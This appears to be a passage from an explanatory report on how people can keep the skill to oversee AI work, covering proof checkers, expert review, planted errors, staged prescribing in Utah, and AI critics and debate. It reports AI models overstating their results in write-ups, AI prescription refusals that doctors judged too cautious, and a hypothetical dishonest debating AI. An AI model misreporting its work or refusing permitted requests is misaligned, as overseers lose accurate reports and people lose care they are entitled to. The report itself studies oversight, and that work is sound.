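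Anthropic's engineers chose tasks for Claude partly by how easily they could check the results. One engineer found Claude excellent for any job where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". A chart of known figures or a small tool that either works or doesn't is easier to check than the design of a large system.

*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that the same difference explains why AI has helped doctors more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a spot that an AI marks on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis it proposes for a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch. The review presents this as a hypothesis, and no trial has yet tested it.

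Checking what an AI has found is also much easier than checking that it has found everything. If an AI lists 19 errors in a research report, Nadia can check whether each one is real. To make sure there isn't a twentieth, she has to read the whole report as carefully as if she had no AI. The breast-screening readers who missed unmarked cancers had the same difficulty.

### Proofs that a computer can check

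Mathematics has gone furthest in removing the need for people to check each step. People or AI systems can write a proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers this way.

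In November 2026, an AI-written Lean proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians didn't have to follow the argument to check whether it was valid. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that they used a new proof checker that had itself been formally verified.

The programs that check proofs can contain bugs, and AI models found several in 2026. Some people feared that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who created the new checker, has not seen an AI do this unless someone told it to. Mathematicians can also run a proof through several independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others.

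The kernel can verify a proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose an AI writes it in Lean as the claim that, however large a number you choose, there are two different primes *p* and *q* above it for which *p* − *q* is at most 2. It's easy to miss that this doesn't require *p* to be the larger prime, so 11 and 101 qualify, because 11 − 101 = −90. A student could prove this statement, and Lean would be right to accept the proof, but it wouldn't be a proof of the twin prime conjecture.

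A person can notice this only if they know the conjecture and can read a few lines of Lean and any definitions those lines rely on. This is far less work than checking a long proof, but it requires knowledge of the subject.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that promotes Lean among mathematicians, is similarly mixed. Lean code is valuable evidence that a theorem is correct, but people need to run some tests before relying on code written by an AI. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. By mid-November, nobody had run these tests systematically. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, but none of the three had Lean code.

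Few people outside mathematics and software can check AI work this way. A council can't write a formal statement of "the mentoring scheme worked" that a computer could prove, because whether it worked depends on facts about pupils and on what the council wanted the scheme to achieve.

### Experts who rejected AI research

Machine learning research is a good test of how much expertise an overseer needs, because an AI can write a paper whose code runs correctly but whose conclusions are wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of AI use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

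The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and had presented experiments too weak to detect an effect as proof that there was none. They had done all the engineering without help, so someone who checked only whether the code ran would have found few problems.

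These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, which few overseers will have done. Ordinary conference reviewers have much less time and often know less about the topic. When a leading AI conference had two committees assess the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The original researchers, however, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and the small sample of two papers, but they consider the papers' faults unambiguous.

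AI reviewers had already raised many of the same problems while the agents were working, but that doesn't mean an overseer could leave the checking to a second AI. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own AI review never recommended acceptance, so its verdicts didn't help anyone tell a hopeless paper from one that needed another week's work. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats and carrying on with the same approach, when an expert in charge could have told them to start again.

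People still need this kind of judgement with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

An AI's account of its work can also mislead an overseer. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an Epoch AI test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated their results. A manager who couldn't have invented either method could still use the 15% figure to recognize the overstatement. But that figure existed only because researchers who knew the field had chosen a suitable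 human method and measured the AI's results against it.

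## Ways to keep overseers capable

Nobody has yet shown how to stop people who oversee AI from losing the skills they need to do it. Yuichi Mori, a doctor who worked on the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now". Researchers have tested three measures on people using AI: making them judge a case before they see the AI's answer, giving them feedback on how they use AI, and having a second AI help with the checking. Support for regular practice without AI and for planting errors for overseers to find comes from aviation, airport security and medicine. So far, there is little evidence for AI-free medical training or Utah's staged checks on AI prescriptions.

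### Regular practice without AI

Under US rules, airline pilots can fly a type of aircraft only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in it, or in an approved simulator, in the previous 90 days. In 2013, after finding an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Employers could similarly have overseers regularly do the work themselves instead of checking it.

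But three landings mostly exercise control of the aircraft, and the pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. Similarly, a programmer who reviews AI-written code would probably gain more from an AI-free day spent tracking down bugs than from one spent writing routine functions.

Research on memory suggests practising about once a month. In *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) taught facts to more than 1,350 people, who reviewed them once after a gap of up to three and a half months. For a test a year later, the best gap was about three to five weeks, or 5% to 10% of the year.

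Checking AI work is different from remembering facts, but monthly practice also had the best results in a trial of a practical skill. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise CPR every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed excellent CPR, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of the other groups, in that order. Only 26 people in the monthly group finished the trial, against nearly 50 in each of the others, so those who stayed may have been unusually motivated. If 21 more had stayed and none had reached that standard, the monthly figure would have been 32%, still the highest but not by much.

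One unaided day a month is about 5% of working time (1 day in 21), but the employer loses less than 5% of output because people still get work done that day. If AI raises someone's output by 15%, as it did for the customer-support agents, a day without it reduces the month's output by about 0.6%. If AI triples output, the reduction is about 3%.

In medicine, having doctors work without AI to keep their skills would mean worse care for some patients. In the colonoscopy trials, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas was 8 percentage points lower without AI. If a clinic turned its system off one day a month, about 48 of every 1,000 patients would be examined without it. In about 4 of those 48, doctors would find no adenoma but would have found one with AI. Doctors would avoid this by practising on recorded examinations instead.

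Monthly days without AI may not be enough. The Polish doctors worked without AI far more often than that, and their detection rate on those days still fell. If the cause was a lapse in attention, they needed a reason to keep looking more than they needed extra practice.

### Planted errors

Airport scanners give screeners a reason to stay alert by adding the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screener learns straight away that it was a test and whether he passed. An employer could similarly plant errors in AI work, as long as someone removes any that the overseer misses.

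Planted errors also let an employer estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose an employer adds 20 decisions with planted errors to a batch of 1,000 housing-benefit decisions. The reviewer finds 16 of the 20 planted errors, or 80%, and 8 real ones. If she is equally good at finding both kinds, the batch contained about 10 real errors (8 / 0.8), and she missed about 2.

Twenty planted errors give a rough estimate, with a margin of about 18 percentage points either way. A hundred would reduce that to about 8 points. This adds only about 2% more decisions to read, but somebody has to invent realistic mistakes, and they can plant only the kinds they have thought of. A council that had never considered pupils changing schools wouldn't plant an error like the one in the report on the mentoring scheme.

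People miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of this effect disappeared when people could correct an answer they had given too quickly, so in some of the misses people had pressed the wrong key by mistake.

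Those slips don't explain why experts miss things at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added images of known breast cancers to a hospital's ordinary screening work. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer.

Twenty planted errors would raise the share of wrong decisions only from 1% to about 3%, so the reviewer would still rarely see one. Short practice sessions full of errors may help more. In a later experiment, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that a short period of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. None of these experiments involved people checking AI, but spotting rare AI errors is a similar problem.

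Employers could also test overseers without AI once or twice a year. Someone who does well on an announced test but misses planted errors in her daily work still has the skill but has stopped paying attention. If she does badly on both, she probably needs retraining. To tell whether she has got worse, the employer needs a score from before she started using AI.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

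Overseers could practise on every case by recording their own judgement before they see the AI's. The AAMC, the US medical schools' association, describes similar teaching guidance, under which students use their brain first and check AI second.

Experiments suggest that people are less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers if they have to decide before seeing its suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Together, the groups given one of these conditions followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. They also liked the system less, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

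But people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may become reluctant to change it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. If an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, a doctor who corrects one more of its errors but overrules two more of its right answers makes one more mistake overall.

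*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which accuracy was similar whether the clinician or the AI gave a diagnosis first. Clinicians scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that chance could explain. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. Judging first therefore did little harm, but these figures give no reason to expect it to improve decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person.

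The better reason for overseers to judge before seeing the AI's answer is to preserve their skill, but no trial has followed overseers long enough to test whether this works. The closest evidence is the chess trial, in which players who had to try a move before seeing the answer improved about twice as much as the others. Those players were still learning, though, and an experienced overseer may need less practice to maintain her skill.

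Judging every case before seeing the AI's answer also uses up much of the time that AI saves. Suppose a case takes 10 minutes to judge from scratch and 3 minutes to check. Doing both every time takes 13 minutes per case. Doing both for a random one in ten cases, and only checking the rest, takes an average of 4 minutes, a third more than checking alone. Every patient or client still benefits from the AI, unlike on an AI-free day.

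Giving people feedback on their own AI use is less burdensome, and it may have helped learners in the fractions experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling*. The paper argues for feedback partly because withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and because people can often get the answers from another AI. For example, an overseer might learn each week how many AI decisions she accepted in under ten seconds, though the experiment didn't test anything like this.

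### Training beginners without AI

All these measures assume that the overseer once had the skill. In Nature Medicine, Ke and colleagues (2026) consider medical students who may never acquire it, and *AI In Dental Education* applies their article to dentists. Ke and colleagues think students could fail to acquire the skill in three ways, which Cottingham (2026) summarises in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*. Students may not learn to reason because AI supplies the answers, they may not learn when to trust AI, and they may stop monitoring their own thinking.

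Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore proposes training in stages. Students would first have to show that they can reason without AI, then practise finding and correcting its errors, and only later learn to work with it on real decisions. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation, also suggests restricting AI until trainees reach basic competence, and monitoring their skills for years afterwards.

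Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI as Teammate* that there is no direct evidence of never-skilling in medical trainees. Ke and colleagues present it as a risk by analogy with other fields. The experiments with Python and school mathematics make the risk plausible, but they tested people within hours.

The theory behind the proposal also gives it only limited support. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Ke and colleagues draw on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners becomes useless or distracting as they learn more. By itself, this effect is a reason to give beginners more guidance. It supports an AI-free stage only if the AI does the reasoning for them instead of guiding it. Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati makes roughly this distinction, and her college uses AI exercises from the first year.

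Tsim and colleagues would decide for each task whether a trainee can use AI, instead of setting rules by year of training. A second-year student on the first day of an emergency rotation would work out the possible causes of a patient's chest pain with a human teacher and no AI. A senior trainee who has seen hundreds of such patients could use AI for the same task. This is sensible because doctors' expertise is uneven. But it relies on trainees to recognise what they don't know, and Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated their performance, so supervisors would have to make many of these decisions.

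An AI-free stage would also be hard to enforce. In a survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of trainee doctors used AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, although 97.1% had received no formal teaching about it. Supervisors could instead question trainees about work they have done with AI. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes one such method, DEFT-AI, which covers the diagnosis, the evidence for it, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on how to use AI. DEFT-AI takes up senior doctors' time, which hospitals are short of.

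Not every missing skill matters, but overseers need to be able to work without the AI when it fails. Surgeons are sometimes in the same position, when they have to abandon a keyhole operation halfway and open the patient up. This makes surgery an awkward example for Ke and colleagues, who say that surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became common never learned to operate without it and don't need to.

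### Staged review in Utah

In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health use AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that doctors check the prescriptions in three stages. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews, at least weekly, every case afterwards until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, a doctor checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the system referred to a person.

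Utah has similar pilot programs for renewing existing prescriptions. The details in the table come from ABC News, the Utah Department of Commerce and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

| Company and task | Doctors check every case | Doctors check a sample | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients beforehand, then afterwards up to 500 | 10% each month | 95% |
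| Legion, renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests beforehand, next 1,000 afterwards | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Doctronic, renewals of 191 common drugs | First phase | 10%, then random checks | Not published in these accounts |

The idea is to check an AI less if it performs well. Nolla must also have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval before each step. The twelve-month pilot runs under Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which bars the company from disclaiming liability for patient harm.

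The first stage is too small to detect rare dangers. If 3% of patients had a serious reaction, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰). An AI that doctors agree with 92% of the time in the long run would also have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 cases.

Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure because doctors disagree with one another. In Doctronic's first five months, its own doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. A second doctor reviewed the rest and sided with the AI on about two-thirds of them, so at least one doctor found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. Doctors also thought 31% of the AI's refusals were too cautious.

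These stages measure the AI's skill but not the doctors'. A doctor who is shown a treatment plan practises approving plans rather than choosing them, and if she tends to go along with the AI, their rate of agreement will rise even if the AI doesn't improve. The state could fix both problems by having doctors use the photographs and questionnaire to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

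In the sampling stage, reviewers check only some of the AI's prescriptions, so they get little practice at catching errors. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 20 were wrong, a 10% sample would contain about 2 of the wrong ones. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to each sample would show whether reviewers were still catching errors.

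The pilot can't do much harm to the doctors' judgement in a year, since for now they probably keep their skill by treating other patients. Acne is also a low-risk condition. But if AI took over most routine prescribing, later reviewers might never have done it themselves.

### AI that helps with the checking

A second AI can look for errors in the first one's work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read an AI's criticisms. OpenAI later trained a model to criticise code, partly on programs in which people had planted bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that this model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also flagged bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone,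 with fewer false alarms.

Suppose Nadia, the trainee at the city council, checks a report with 20 errors, and an AI critic finds 16 of them but wrongly flags 6 other points. Judging these 22 points is far quicker than searching the whole report, but she has to know enough to reject the 6 false ones. If she also reads the report herself and catches half of what the critic missed, 2 errors remain instead of 4.

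Debate is meant to help people judge questions they couldn't answer alone. Two AIs argue for different answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people about stories that they couldn't read but the AIs could quote. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people also judged claims about Covid-19 more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single AI.

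Debate can make up for some of the knowledge a judge lacks, particularly when a quotation can settle the matter. But Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no benefit when people read one round of arguments, written by other people, for the right and the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described a harder problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so long and tangled that the honest one can't point to the flaw, leaving a judge without expertise little basis for a decision.

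These experiments measured how well people performed with assistance, so they can't show whether people who rely on critics or debates become worse at finding errors on their own. Experts are still needed alongside newer AI reviewers. The reviewers that assessed the AI agents' research papers raised many valid objections, but someone had to recognise which were fatal.
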